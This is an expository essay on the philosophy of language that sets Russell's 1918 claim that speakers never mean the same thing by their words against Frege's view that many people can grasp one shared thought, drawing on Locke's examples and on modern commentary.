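# Can two people mean exactly the same thing by their words?

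## What would it take for two people to mean the same thing?

Two answers from the early years of modern logic still shape how philosophers of language discuss whether two people can mean exactly the same thing by their words. In 1918 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell claimed that people do not mean the same thing by a word, and that talk would be impossible if they did. The German mathematician and logician Gottlob Frege held that many people can have the same thought. To judge between them, we first need to distinguish the parts of what is called meaning, because two speakers may share one part and differ in another.

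### One sentence, two people

Suppose a woman says to her brother, "The moon is smaller than the earth," and he understands her. What do they now have in common?

The word "moon" stands for the same ball of rock for both her and him. The thing in the world that a word stands for is its *reference*. They also agree on what the world would have to be like for the sentence to be true. Those circumstances are the sentence's *truth conditions*, and a person can know them without knowing whether they hold. For example, a child who doesn't know how big the moon is can still understand what would settle the question.

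Two people talking about the moon may have different things in mind. She may picture a thin crescent over a roof, while he remembers a photograph of an astronaut on a grey plain and feels faintly sad. Such images, feelings and associations are *ideas*, which are private to one person's mind. In *Sense and Reference*, the English translation of an essay he published in German in 1892, Frege (1948) uses the sentence "The moon is smaller than the earth" to warn against confusing ideas with the subject of the conversation. Someone who says this is talking about the moon, and would say "my idea of the moon" if they meant a mental picture.

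The fourth item, which is harder to notice, is the *thought*. In Frege's use of the word, a thought is what a declarative sentence expresses and what a person can believe, doubt or deny. Two sentences can have the same truth conditions and still express different thoughts. Frege compared "The morning star is a body illuminated by the sun" with "The evening star is a body illuminated by the sun". Both names stand for Venus, so the two sentences are true in the same circumstances. Yet a person who did not know that the morning star is the evening star could accept the first sentence and reject the second. Arithmetic provides a more obvious example. "Seven and five make twelve" and "There is no largest prime number" are both true in all circumstances, but many schoolchildren believe the first without having considered the second.

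The difference arises because each name presents Venus in its own way. The way a word presents its reference is its *sense*. In Frege's clearest example, three lines, a, b and c, each join a corner of a triangle to the midpoint of the opposite side. "The point where a and b meet" and "the point where b and c meet" have the same reference, since all three lines cross at one point, but they pick it out in different ways, so it takes some geometry to discover that the points are the same. An expression can even have a sense and no reference. Anyone with a little mathematics understands "the least rapidly convergent series", but there is no such series, because for every series that converges another converges more slowly. The sense of a whole sentence is the thought it expresses. Frege took the reference of a sentence to be its truth value, the circumstance that it is true or false. This has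 the odd-sounding result that all true sentences have the same reference, so two people whose sentences shared only a reference would have very little in common.

Frege explained how reference, sense and idea are related by describing someone looking at the moon through a telescope. The moon is like the reference, the image that the lens projects inside the telescope is like the sense, and the image on the observer's retina is like the idea. The image in the telescope shows the moon from only one side and depends on where the telescope stands, but several observers can use it, and the telescope could be set up so that they use it at the same time. Each observer would still have a separate retinal image.

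The telescope analogy illustrates the view but doesn't prove it. A doubter could accept everything about lenses and retinas and reply that, in language, each person looks through a private telescope. Frege rejects that reply briefly in his 1892 essay, on the grounds that one can hardly deny that humanity has a common store of thoughts which it passes from one generation to the next. He didn't argue the point properly until later.

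Frege also accepted that people may attach different senses to the same name. In a footnote, he imagined one man who takes "Aristotle" to mean the pupil of Plato and teacher of Alexander the Great, and another who takes it to mean the teacher of Alexander who was born in Stagira. The two attach different senses to the sentence "Aristotle was born in Stagira". Frege was willing to tolerate this in everyday speech so long as the reference stayed the same, though he wanted no such variation in a science. He held that two people can share a sense, even if they sometimes don't, but that they can never share an idea.

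### One thing, or two things that are alike

Frege's telescope comparison shows what prevents it. He remarked that two observers' retinal images would hardly even be congruent, because eyes differ in shape, and that a true coincidence is out of the question. Congruent figures have the same shape and size but are still two figures, whereas figures that coincide are one figure.

English uses "same" for two relations. Two people may drive the same car because they bought the same model or because they share one car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* gives the usual terms for these relations, qualitative identity and numerical identity. Things are qualitatively identical to the degree that they share properties, so a poodle has more qualitative identity with another poodle than with a Great Dane. Numerical identity is the relation that everything has only to itself, and it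 has no degrees. By Leibniz's Law, if x and y are numerically identical, everything true of x is true of y, so a single truth about x that fails for y shows that they are two things.

By this test, the woman's idea of the moon and her brother's are two ideas, however closely they resemble each other, because hers came into being in her mind during her telephone call and his did not. If the meaning of a word were an idea in this sense, a private mental item, then by definition two people could never mean the very same thing. The philosopher Kent Bach (1998) makes a related point in *Ambiguity* about the puzzle of how two people can have "the same idea" of a unicorn. This is no longer puzzling once we distinguish the idea as an event in somebody's mind from the idea as an abstract concept that people can share. A sceptic could still doubt that such abstract concepts exist.

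It matters whether speakers share one meaning or have two very similar ones, because identity is transitive and similarity is not. If A is identical with B, and B with C, then A is identical with C. But in a row of a hundred paint samples that runs from red to yellow in steps too small to see, each sample looks just like its neighbour, while the two ends look nothing alike. The chain of similarity can break in even fewer steps when the basis of comparison changes. A shark is like a whale in shape and habitat, and a whale is like a bat in giving milk, but a shark is not much like a bat.

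Psychologists have faced this problem too. Similarity may not work like closeness on a map. Amos Tversky explained in *Features of Similarity* that if it did, then whenever a is quite similar to b, and b to c, a and c could not be very dissimilar. The shark and the bat seem to violate that rule. Tversky also noticed that reversing a comparison can change its meaning. "A man is like a tree" suggests that the man has roots, whereas "a tree is like a man" suggests that the tree has a life history.

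The difference between having the same thought and having a similar one matters when a remark passes through, for example, twenty people. If each hearer takes away exactly the thought the speaker had, the twentieth person has the same thought as the first. If each takes away only a similar thought, the last version may bear little relation to the original, even if every exchange goes well. People can limit this drift by asking questions and correcting one another, but similarity alone does not rule it out.

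### What the word means and what the speaker means

So far the woman on the telephone has meant what her words mean, but people often mean something else. The teaching notes *Kripke on Donnellan* describe a burglar who tells his partner that the cops are around the corner. That is what his words mean, but he may well have meant that the two of them should get out. A teacher whose whole letter of recommendation praises a student's handwriting and punctuality also means something beyond what the words mean.

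In *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), the philosopher Saul Kripke extended the distinction from whole remarks to names and descriptions. Suppose a guest at a party sees Maria's twin sister, mistakes her for Maria, and says, "Maria is leaving early." In the guests' common language, the name refers to Maria, but the guest has her sister in mind. A friend who makes the same mistake will understand him, but one who knows better will have to work out whom he means. Whether two people mean the same thing can therefore be a question about their common language or about a particular occasion, and the answers can differ.

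Some failures to share a meaning come from the language itself. A word is *ambiguous* if it has more than one meaning, as "bat" can mean a flying animal or a piece of sports equipment. A word is *vague* if there are borderline cases where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "Bald" is vague because some men are plainly bald and others plainly aren't, but for many men no fact about English settles the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives both examples. Asking "the animal?" usually clears up an ambiguity, but no question can establish exactly where baldness begins, because speakers have never fixed a boundary.

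Differences in meaning are harder to catch when a word has several related meanings, which linguists call polysemy. Liu (2025) warns in *Polysemy and Philosophy* that polysemy is hard to define precisely. Being in a car, in therapy and in trouble all have something to do with containment, but it is not obvious whether "in" has one broad meaning or several narrow ones. Two people could understand such a word differently for years before a conversation revealed the difference.

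Some gaps in what a hearer learns are not defects of these kinds. "I am hungry" has the same meaning whoever says it, but it is about a different person with each speaker because "I" refers to whoever is speaking. The phrase "one of my sisters" has a clear meaning but leaves open which sister. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this underspecification from ambiguity, since nothing in the phrase has two meanings.

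### Locke's gold and Locke's violet

A person could clear away every ambiguity and still wonder whether anyone else meant the same thing. The English philosopher John Locke gave this worry its classic form at the end of the seventeenth century. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, he wrote that words directly stand for "nothing but the ideas in the mind of him that uses them". He reasoned that nobody can make a word stand for something he has no idea of, because he wouldn't know what the word stood for.

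Locke illustrated this with the word "gold". A child who has noticed only the metal's bright yellow colour uses "gold" for that colour, and so calls the same colour in a peacock's tail gold too. Someone more observant adds heaviness to the idea, a third person adds that the metal melts, and a fourth that it can be hammered into shape. They all use the same word, but according to Locke each of them can apply it only to his own idea.

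This account raises a problem when combined with Locke's view of what speech is for. People talk in order to be understood, and Locke held that this happens only when the speaker's sound excites in the hearer the idea to which the speaker applies it. Otherwise the two are in effect speaking two languages. But he also held that no one can make others have the same ideas when they use the same words. Even the emperor Augustus, he recalled, admitted that he could not make a new Latin word. Common usage ties sounds to ideas only loosely, and most people assume without checking that their neighbours' ideas match their own. If Locke was right on both counts, the speakers in every successful conversation rely on an untested assumption that their ideas match.

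With gold they could at least test for a difference, since the child's mistake about the peacock reveals it. Locke's *Essay II* describes a difference that nothing would reveal. Suppose people's sense organs differed so that a violet produced in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produced in another's, and vice versa. Both men would have learned to call violets "blue" and marigolds "yellow". They would sort flowers alike and never disagree over a colour word, and neither could enter the other's body to compare ideas.

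Locke was inclined to think that the same object usually produces very similar ideas in different people. He added that the opposite supposition, even if proved, would be of little use for knowledge or daily life. He worried less about simple ideas such as colours than about ideas such as justice. Someone who doubts whether he uses "blue" as others do can look at a violet, but there is no sample of justice to inspect, so he has only other people's use of the word to go by.

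Locke was untroubled by the possibility that a violet might produce the idea of blue in one man and yellow in another, but this is hard to reconcile with his theory of words. If a hearer understands only by having the speaker's idea, these two men fail to understand each other whenever they discuss the colours of flowers, even though nothing goes wrong in their dealings. Locke could have avoided this problem, because he says in the same chapter that "blue" stands for a distinguishing mark in the violet itself, whatever that mark consists of. On that account, the two men are talking about the same feature of the flower, and their sentences are true in the same circumstances, though their ideas differ. Whether they also have the same thought depends on whether the way the colour looks to each of them is part of what "blue" expresses.

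That leaves two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether there is anything between the violet that everyone can point to and the picture that only one person has, which two minds can share and which is strictly identical for both. Frege said there is. Russell, who tied a word's meaning to the things each speaker is directly aware of, denied it. The second question is how much sameness a conversation needs. The hearer may have to grasp the speaker's exact thought, or a similar thought may be enough, or it may be enough that both are talking about the same violet.

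## Why did Russell say that people do not mean the same thing by a word?

Early in 1918, Russell gave eight lectures in London on logical atomism, the view that the world consists of many separate things with qualities and relations, and that analysis can in theory reach the simplest of them. In the second lecture, he claimed that people do not mean the same thing by a word. He had often heard people call this difference a misfortune, but he disagreed. "It would be absolutely fatal if people meant the same things by their words," he said, because nobody could then hold a conversation (Russell, 1972, *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*).

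Russell spent about a page on the remark and its defence before returning to the analysis of facts. His argument for this paradoxical-sounding remark rests on a theory of knowledge that he had published several years earlier.

### From acquaintance to meaning

Russell distinguished two ways of knowing about a thing. A person is *acquainted* with an object when he is directly aware of it, as when he hears a noise. He knows an object only *by description* when he knows that exactly one thing has a certain property but cannot identify it with anything he is acquainted with. Before an election, for example, everyone knows that the candidate with the most votes will win, though no one yet knows who that is. The example comes from Russell's 1910–11 essay "Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description", in *Mysticism and Logic and Other Essays*.

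Russell used "acquainted" much more narrowly than we do in "I am acquainted with my neighbour". He thought people could be acquainted with *sense-data*, such as a patch of colour as someone sees it, and with *universals*, the qualities and relations that many things can share, such as yellow or coming before. He did not think they could be acquainted with physical objects or other people's minds. He also held that a person can understand a proposition only if it consists wholly of things they are acquainted with, since nobody can judge or suppose something without knowing what it is about.

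With this theory in the background, the argument of 1918 goes as follows.

1. The meaning that a speaker attaches to a word depends on the objects with which the speaker is acquainted.
2. Different people are acquainted with different objects.
3. So if every word had to have one meaning for everybody, people could use a word together only if they shared the acquaintance it calls for.
4. They share too little acquaintance for that, and would "have to talk only about logic".
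5. But people do talk to one another about streets, statesmen and foreign countries, so they must attach different meanings to their words.

Russell stated the first two steps and the result about logic outright. The third step connects the first two to that result, and the fifth is the obvious fact that makes the result absurd. He added that a world in which people talked only about logic would not be wholly undesirable.

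People could still discuss logic because, in Russell's view, its statements mention nothing in particular. One of his examples is that if one class is part of another, whatever belongs to the first also belongs to the second. Two people could both understand that even if they had never seen any of the same things.

### "Red", "this" and "Piccadilly"

Russell used the word "red" to support the first step. He asked his audience to suppose that it stands for one particular shade. He claimed that a person can learn its meaning only by seeing red things, not by studying languages or looking the word up in a dictionary.

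Russell argued that a dictionary that defined red as the colour with the greatest wavelength would give a true description of red but not the meaning of the word. A person who knows nothing about wavelengths can see that a thing is red. Conversely, someone who could not see red might master the physics and still not understand "This is red" as other people do. Since a person can know that "This is red" is true without knowing that "This has the colour with the greatest wavelength" is true, the two sentences express different propositions. Frege had used much the same argument to distinguish thoughts about the morning star from thoughts about the evening star.

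The example shows at most that a person who has never seen red doesn't share the usual meaning of the word. It gives no reason to think that two people with ordinary eyesight mean different things by it.

The word "this" supports Russell's view better. He held up a piece of chalk and said "This is white", but asked the audience to think about what they saw when they looked at the chalk, not the chalk itself. Each of them was looking from a different place and so had a different sense-datum. If "this" stands strictly for the sense-datum, it stands for different things for the speaker and a hearer. Russell thought that it seldom meant the same thing from one moment to the next, even to one person. When a member of the audience asked how anyone could then make an argument, Russell answered that he could keep a "this" going for a minute or two, which was long enough to get "some little way" if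 one argued quickly.

In everyday English "this" works much like "I", and if a speaker points at the chalk, he and his hearers can all take "this" to refer to the chalk. In Russell's strict use there is no such shared object, so the hearer cannot find out what the speaker means by looking where he points. Russell still called "this" a proper name, and said it was almost the only one he could think of. He defined a proper name as a word for a particular, and held that nobody can name a particular without being acquainted with it. On this view "Socrates" was not a proper name for anyone alive in 1918, because none of them was acquainted with Socrates. People who used his name were really using a description, such as "the master of Plato" or "the philosopher who drank the hemlock".

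The third example is Piccadilly, a street in central London. Russell said that people who are acquainted with the street mean something quite different by its name from anything that a person who had never been to London could mean. If a Londoner travels abroad and talks at length about Piccadilly, he conveys propositions to his hearers that are entirely different from those in his own mind. They may know a great deal about the street, but they don't know what a person knows while walking along it.

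By Russell's strict standard, however, Londoners aren't acquainted with Piccadilly either, because he had excluded physical objects. Earlier in the same lecture he had argued that a correct analysis of "Piccadilly is a pleasant street" would contain nothing that corresponds to the word "Piccadilly". Defining the street would mean speaking of the various material things that occupy a certain stretch of ground at various times, and Russell counted collections of that kind as "logical fictions". The example therefore has to be restated as a difference in how the Londoner and the foreigner describe the street, since neither has the street itself as part of his thought. The Londoner is acquainted with sights and sounds that he has met on the street, and he thinks of Piccadilly as the street where he met them. The foreigner thinks of it as an important street in London, or as the one the traveller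 keeps talking about.

### A perfect language with one speaker

After the remark about Piccadilly, Russell described a logically perfect language. It would have exactly one word for each simple object and would express everything else by combining those words. Apart from words such as "or", "not" and "if", the words in a sentence would correspond one to one with the components of the fact the sentence states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Logical Atomism* describes the aim as a language that could in principle express every truth using only logical words and words for simple particulars, qualities and relations.

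Russell said that a logically perfect language would be intolerably long-winded and that its vocabulary would be "very largely private to one speaker". The privacy follows from his account of names. The language could not contain "Socrates", "Piccadilly" or "Rumania", because those are not names of simple things. Its names would have to be names of particulars the speaker is acquainted with, such as a momentary patch of white. A hearer who isn't acquainted with that patch cannot understand its name, and a dictionary can't help, because the name of a simple thing has no definition. Russell said only that the names would be private. Speakers might still share words for qualities and relations, which is presumably why he wrote "largely".

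The notation of *Principia Mathematica*, the work in which Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to derive mathematics from logic, was a language that people could share. Russell described it as having only syntax and no vocabulary. For example, it can express a statement of the form "If every F is G, and every G is H, then every F is H." The letters mark places where words could go, and anybody can follow the statement without knowing of a single thing that is F. If a user replaces F with "scarlet", only people who have seen scarlet will fully understand the result, and if he replaces it with a name for the patch he sees at this moment, only he will. Russell hoped that the notation would become a logically perfect language once someone supplied a vocabulary, but by his own account the vocabulary would also introduce private meanings. He later became less sure even of the logical words.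 Faulkner (2008), in *Russell's Misunderstanding of the Tractatus on Ordinary Language*, quotes his 1923 view that they are as vague as all other words when human beings use them.

Russell wanted a perfect language for philosophy but not for daily life. Faulkner explains that Russell thought English was too vague for philosophical analysis. In daily life, however, he considered the imperfection of ordinary words a great advantage, and said that people "mercifully" have no unambiguous language. If they did, a traveller could not tell his family what he had seen abroad, because his words would mean nothing to people who had not seen it themselves. In an ordinary language he can say "The main square was full of soldiers", and his family can understand him in terms of squares and soldiers they have seen.

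"Ambiguous" is a misleading word for this. Asking which of two meanings the speaker had in mind would clear up "bat", but it would not clear up "the main square" for the traveller's family.

### How two people can talk about Bismarck

If the traveller conveys "entirely different propositions" from those in his mind, it is hard to see how he has told his family anything. Russell did not explain this in the lecture, but he had already given an answer in the essay on acquaintance and description, using the example of Otto von Bismarck, the first Chancellor of the German Empire.

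When several people judge that Bismarck was an astute diplomatist, they may think of him in different ways. Bismarck, if he was acquainted with himself, could use his own name simply to stand for himself. A friend was acquainted only with sense-data that he connected with Bismarck's body, and so thought of him as the man with a certain face or voice. People who came later might think of him as the first Chancellor of the German Empire. Even that description will differ slightly among them, because "German" reminds one person of travels in Germany and another of the country's shape on a map. Russell thought that some such difference was bound to remain, because for us to know that a description applies to somebody, it must lead back at some point to a particular with which we are acquainted, even if this is only testimony we have heard or read.

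The theory of descriptions, which Russell had introduced in 1905, makes it possible to say exactly what these people have in common. On that theory, "The F is G" means that exactly one thing is F, and that this thing is G. In symbols:

∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx)

Suppose one speaker judges that "the first Chancellor of the German Empire was an astute diplomatist", and another judges that "the man whose face I saw at that dinner was an astute diplomatist". They judge different propositions, since one involves an office and the other a face. But if the same man is the only person who fits each description, both judgements are true if he was an astute diplomatist and false if he wasn't.

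Russell held that both speakers would like to assert the proposition "b was an astute diplomatist", where b is Bismarck himself. He thought such a proposition contains the thing it is about. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proposition that Callisto orbits Jupiter contains the moon and the planet themselves. Only Bismarck could make the judgement about b, because only he could be acquainted with Bismarck. Everyone else can only describe the proposition and know that it is true. According to Russell, people can still communicate because their descriptions, however varied, describe the same proposition as long as they are correct. Similarly, two clerks can discuss a sealed letter that neither has read, even if one thinks of it as the letter on top of the pile and the other as the letter from Hamburg.

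For this to work, the speakers must know that their descriptions fit the same man, but neither can inspect the description in the other's mind. Russell's discussion of Julius Caesar suggests part of a solution. A person who has forgotten everything else about Caesar can still think of him as "the man whose name was Julius Caesar". A hearer can form such a description as soon as he hears the name. If two men have the same name, the description will mislead him, and he has to ask which man the speaker means.

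Falsehoods are a more serious difficulty, because Russell's explanation refers to a *true* proposition about Bismarck, and people also communicate when one of them is lying or mistaken. In 1903 Russell could have said that a liar and his victim both describe the same false proposition, because he then believed that false propositions exist as complexes just as true ones do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the views he later gave up. In his 1918 lectures, he pointed out that the same fact makes "Socrates is dead" true and "Socrates is not dead" false. This could repair his explanation, since a liar and his victim could have in common the fact about Bismarck that makes the lie false. Russell did not apply the point to Bismarck, but it would cover both true and false statements.

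### Different meanings or different knowledge?

A woman who has only read about Piccadilly might visit it and say, "It's narrower than I thought." She has learned something about the same street that she used to think was wide. It is natural to say that she now knows more about the street, while the word "Piccadilly" still means what it did. If that is right, the Londoner and the foreigner also differ only in what they know. Russell left himself open to this objection by explaining the difference between them in terms of what the foreigner would not *know*.

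Russell insisted on a distinction of this kind in the same lecture. Some philosophers influenced by Hegel held that a person cannot properly understand one thing without knowing all its relations, and therefore everything in the universe. Russell answered that acquaintance with a particular is enough to understand its name completely, and that further facts about the particular cannot add to that understanding. If learning more about a patch of colour doesn't change the meaning of its name, it isn't obvious why learning more about Piccadilly should change the meaning of "Piccadilly".

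Russell can reply that "Piccadilly" is not a name in his strict sense. It stands in for a description that the speaker forms from things he knows, so a change in his knowledge can change what he means. The reply is consistent, but it means that different acquaintance shows a difference in what two people mean by an ordinary name only if such names are disguised descriptions and the description in a speaker's mind is what the word means for him.

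That second claim depends on what counts as meaning. In the first lecture, Russell declined to say what he meant by "meaning". He thought the notion was always more or less psychological, and that explaining it required bringing in what people know and probably also what they associate with a symbol. Faulkner quotes his recollection that he first became interested in defining "meaning" in 1918, and had until then treated language as "transparent". The Londoner and the foreigner clearly mean different things if meaning includes whatever is in a speaker's mind when he uses a word. But they may mean exactly the same thing if meaning is what the word contributes to the truth or falsity of sentences in their common language, because "Piccadilly is a pleasant street" is about one street whoever says it. Russell gave good reasons to think that they differ in the first sense, but none to think that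 they differ in the second. His account of Bismarck in fact requires something to stay fixed. He wrote that as long as people use a name correctly, the only constant thing is the object to which it applies.

The argument also proves less about general words than Russell suggested. The particulars people are acquainted with may all be private, but universals are not. In the earlier essay he said that anyone intelligent enough who has seen enough yellow things becomes aware of the universal yellow. Two such people are aware of the same thing, so by Russell's principles they could mean the same by "yellow". People who insisted on identical meanings could therefore discuss more than logic. They could agree that yellow is less like blue than green is, or that if one event comes before a second and the second before a third, the first comes before the third. A defender of Russell might answer that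 nobody can be sure two people have the same shade in mind, as Locke's violet and marigold suggest, and experimenters have since tried to measure such differences. But that answer would only give a reason to doubt that people share a meaning, whereas Russell claimed that they could not talk if they did.

### The number 2 and the privacy of thought

Russell did not always emphasize differences in what speakers mean. *Russell's Seventeen Private-Language Arguments* (Dejnozka, 1991) collects arguments from across his career that what people think and talk about cannot be private to a single mind. The earliest dates from 1900, though philosophers usually associate such arguments with Russell's former pupil, Ludwig Wittgenstein.

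There is only one number 2, and two people can think of it, so it cannot be part of anybody's mind. If 2 were merely an idea in somebody's mind, my 2 would be one thing and yours another, and there would be as many numbers 2 as there are minds. Defining 2 as whatever all these ideas have in common does not solve the problem. If numbers are ideas, this common element must be an idea too, so mine will again differ from yours, and so on without end. Russell argued similarly that if a truth existed only in one mind, no other mind could know it.

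In 1912 Russell used similar reasoning about whiteness. One person's act of thinking is necessarily a different event from another person's, so if whiteness were itself an act of thinking, no two people could think of it, and no one could think of it twice. Dejnozka reports Russell Wahl's objection that these early arguments concern the objects of thought, not language. Dejnozka granted the point but answered that the same objects are also the meanings of Russell's names.

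Russell's 1918 argument largely fits with his earlier one, because neither treats meanings as ideas. In the essay that contains the Bismarck example, he denied that a judgement about Caesar contains an "idea" of Caesar. He thought such ideas would form a veil between people and things, so that nobody would ever know the things themselves. Locke also concluded that speakers mean different things, but he held that a speaker's words stand for ideas in that speaker's mind, whereas Russell held that the words, once analysed, stand for objects of which the speaker is directly aware. Some of those objects, like whiteness, are open to everybody, while others, like the patch of white that a person sees from his own chair, are not.

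The same distinction helps with a problem that Dejnozka finds in the early arguments. If anything two people can both think of must lie outside their minds, it seems they can never discuss anybody's thoughts or feelings. But a dentist who cannot have his patient's toothache can still think of it by description, as the pain that this patient has in that tooth, just as a historian can think of Bismarck without being acquainted with him.

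The two positions do conflict over the number 2 itself. In 1900, Russell had argued that two people must be thinking of one definite object called 2. He could no longer argue this in 1918, because the last lecture of *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism* treats 2 as the class of all couples and classes as logical fictions. Numbers, as classes of classes, are then "fictions of fictions". But he could still claim that nothing about 2 is private. "There are exactly two Fs" means that there is an x that is F and a y that is F, that x is not y, and that anything that is F is either x or y. Apart from the letter F, this statement contains only logical words, so two people can understand it without sharing acquaintance with any particular.

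Russell came to treat physical objects in the same way. In 1912 he had argued that there must be something beyond private sense-data if different people are to deal with the same object. By 1918 he had replaced the object with a system of appearances. A chair presents one appearance to him and a different one to each member of his audience, and these appearances, along with its later ones, make up the chair. So everyone can still talk about the same chair, though each person is acquainted with a different part of the system.

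Russell continued to soften the contrast between private and public. Dejnozka shows that in 1921 he treated it as a matter of degree. He held that two people probably never have exactly similar sensations of one object at the same moment, but that even a toothache has connections with outward things, such as cavities, from which another person can infer it. By 1948 he was saying that language must be public for people to communicate, and that what is most personal in an experience tends to be lost when it is put into words. This nearly reverses his 1918 passage about Piccadilly, in which the experience of walking along the street was part of what a Londoner meant by its name. He now thought that the word mostly left out such experiences, which Frege had always excluded from the thought.

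## Why did Frege hold that many people can have the same thought?

Frege published his main argument on this subject, *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought"), in 1918, the year of Russell's lectures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege (1848—1925)* describes the essay as a later draft of work he had begun in the 1890s. Frege was opposing the view that logic is the study of how people think, not replying to Russell. Errors and superstitions have causes just as knowledge does, so an account of how someone came to believe a theorem cannot replace a proof. Logic is concerned with truth, and Frege wanted to know what sort of thing can be true.

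Frege held that the thought a sentence expresses excludes much of what the sentence conveys. Whether a speaker says "horse", "steed" or "nag" makes no difference to the thought. "Alfred has not come yet" suggests that somebody expects Alfred, but the sentence isn't false if nobody does, so that suggestion isn't part of the thought. Two people can therefore have the same thought even if the sentence expressing it sounds grand to one and comical to the other.

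Two people can also have the same thought without agreeing about it. Frege distinguished grasping a thought from judging it to be true, and both from asserting it. Suppose a pupil asks whether the square on the longest side of a right-angled triangle equals the sum of the squares on the other two sides. A teacher who answers "Yes" asserts the thought contained in the pupil's question, and a teacher who answers "No" rejects that same thought.

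### My theorem and yours

Frege held that ideas are private to one person's mind, cannot be seen or touched, and exist only because somebody has them. He imagined walking with a colour-blind companion who cannot find a strawberry among its leaves. Frege thought we cannot answer whether the companion sees the leaf as red, the berry as green, or both in some colour Frege has never seen. He considered the question, strictly speaking, nonsensical, because comparing two people's impressions would require bringing both into one mind. Locke, by contrast, had allowed that the same violet might look different to two men.

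If thoughts were ideas, the thought I express with Pythagoras's theorem would be part of my mind, and the one you express would be part of yours. We should then speak of "my Pythagorean theorem" and "your Pythagorean theorem" rather than "the Pythagorean theorem". The word "true" would raise the same problem, since each of us might be using it for some feature of our own ideas, and I could not know whether your ideas had a similar feature.

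Frege argued that if thoughts were ideas in individual minds, no science could be common to many people. I might have my science and you yours, but nothing in mine could contradict anything in yours. Frege compared us to two people quarrelling over whether a hundred-mark note is genuine when each means the note in his own pocket and uses "genuine" in his own sense. He added that someone who takes thoughts to be ideas could not dispute Frege's denial of that view, because by that person's own account the denial would be something in Frege's mind and no concern of theirs.

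But people do work on the same theorems and contradict one another about them, so thoughts are not ideas. Frege assumed that people do this, and a sceptic could reject the assumption by claiming that a person can think only about his own ideas. On that view, the companion, the meadow and the quarrel might all be a dream.

Frege answered that an idea needs an owner, and that the owner is not one of his own ideas. If he were, his mind would contain him, along with his mind, which would contain him again, and so on without end. So when I judge that I am not in pain, I am thinking about myself, and I am not one of my ideas. This removes the sceptic's reason for saying that I could never think about other people, though it does not prove that they exist.

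### The third realm

Thoughts are not physical things either. We can see the sun, but the thought that it has risen is not an object that sends light into our eyes. Frege concluded that we must recognise a "third realm" for thoughts, besides the outer world of things and the inner world of ideas. Like ideas, thoughts cannot be perceived by the senses, but like physical things, they can exist without anyone having them. Pythagoras's theorem was true before anyone discovered it, just as a planet affected other planets before any astronomer saw it.

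The argument succeeds against the view that meanings are private ideas, but it is less clear that what people share has to be a thought in Frege's sense. Suppose one astronomer says that the morning star has an atmosphere, and another says that the evening star has none. They cannot both be right, because they are both talking about Venus. But by Frege's own test, the first astronomer asserts a different thought from the one the second denies, because someone could rationally accept both claims. So people can contradict each other without sharing a thought, provided that their words have the same reference.

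Shared truth conditions alone would not be enough to give mathematicians a common science. Mathematical theorems are all true in all circumstances, so a theorem of geometry and a theorem of number theory have the same truth conditions even though they are about different things. But someone who wanted to do without Frege's thoughts could say that two geometers also use the parts of the sentence to refer to the same triangles, squares and relation of equality, combined in the same way. This is close to Russell's view that a proposition contains the things it is about, and it seems to give geometers all they need for a common science.

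Shared reference does not ensure that people will notice when they contradict each other. The two astronomers could go home believing that they had discussed different stars, whereas two geometers who disagree about Pythagoras's theorem usually know at once that they disagree. A shared thought would explain this, which is a better argument for Frege's view than the mere fact that people contradict each other, but it is still not conclusive. *Asymmetries between 'you' and 'I'* (Valente, 2025) describes a rival account of how hearers learn from speakers, which requires only that the exchange lead the hearer to the right reference reliably and not by luck. The geometers may likewise have reliable ways of telling that they are discussing the same triangles.

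### How does anyone grasp a thought?

Frege placed thoughts outside both the mind and the physical world, so he needed to explain how anybody comes to have one. He said that we see a thing, have an idea and *grasp* a thought. Grasping does not create the thought, but brings the thinker into a relation with something that already existed, which leaves open what that relation is. On the usual reading of Frege, thoughts come first and people's grasping and judging are explained by them. For Kamangar (2021), the difficulty for this reading is the connection between thoughts and what goes on in people's minds. Rousse (2015), in *Demythologizing the Third Realm*, discusses an "enigmatic passage" in which Frege mentions a "non-sensible something" without which everyone would remain shut up in his inner world. Frege's theory needs such a thing, but the phrase does not explain how it works.

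The best reply is to equate grasping a thought with understanding the sentence that expresses it, as the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez does in a passage Valente quotes. We then don't need to picture the mind reaching out to a distant object. Frege himself regretted that he could not hand his readers a thought, as a mineralogist hands round a rock crystal, and had to present it in a sentence. A pupil who understands Pythagoras's theorem knows that a triangle without a right angle is not a counterexample, and can work out the third side of a right-angled triangle from the other two. If another pupil understands the sentence in the same way, both have grasped the same thought.

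This makes grasping much less mysterious, but it also leaves less for the third realm to explain. The pupils' abilities now explain how they can agree or disagree, and "the thought" may be only a name for what their understanding has in common. Frege would object that the theorem was true before there were any pupils. His opponent can grant this and say that what held then was a fact about triangles.

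### Aristotle and Dr Lauben

Pythagoras's theorem is a favourable example for Frege because it is not about any particular person or place. But he conceded that two men can attach different senses to a proper name such as "Aristotle". If one thinks of Aristotle as Plato's pupil, he needs historical evidence to know that Aristotle was born in Stagira. If the other thinks of him as a teacher born in Stagira, he can know this from the sense he gives the name, provided that there was such a person.

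In a proof, a difference of this kind could lead one reader to accept a line as obvious where another found a gap. This helps explain why Frege barred such differences from science but tolerated them in conversation. He asked only that a word in a natural language have the same sense whenever it occurred in the same context. His doubts about ordinary language also led him to design his own notation for proofs.

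In 1918 Frege gave a longer example. Dr Gustav Lauben says, "I have been wounded." Leo Peter hears him, and a few days later reports, "Dr Gustav Lauben has been wounded." Rudolf Lingens hears both remarks. Peter and Lingens both understand "Dr Gustav Lauben" as the only doctor living in a certain house they both know, so they attach the same thought to Peter's sentence. But Lingens doesn't know Lauben personally, and doesn't realise that Lauben was the man who said he was wounded. Lingens speaks perfect German and remembers what he heard, yet he cannot tell that the two remarks concern the same event. Frege concluded that Peter did not express the same thought as Lauben.

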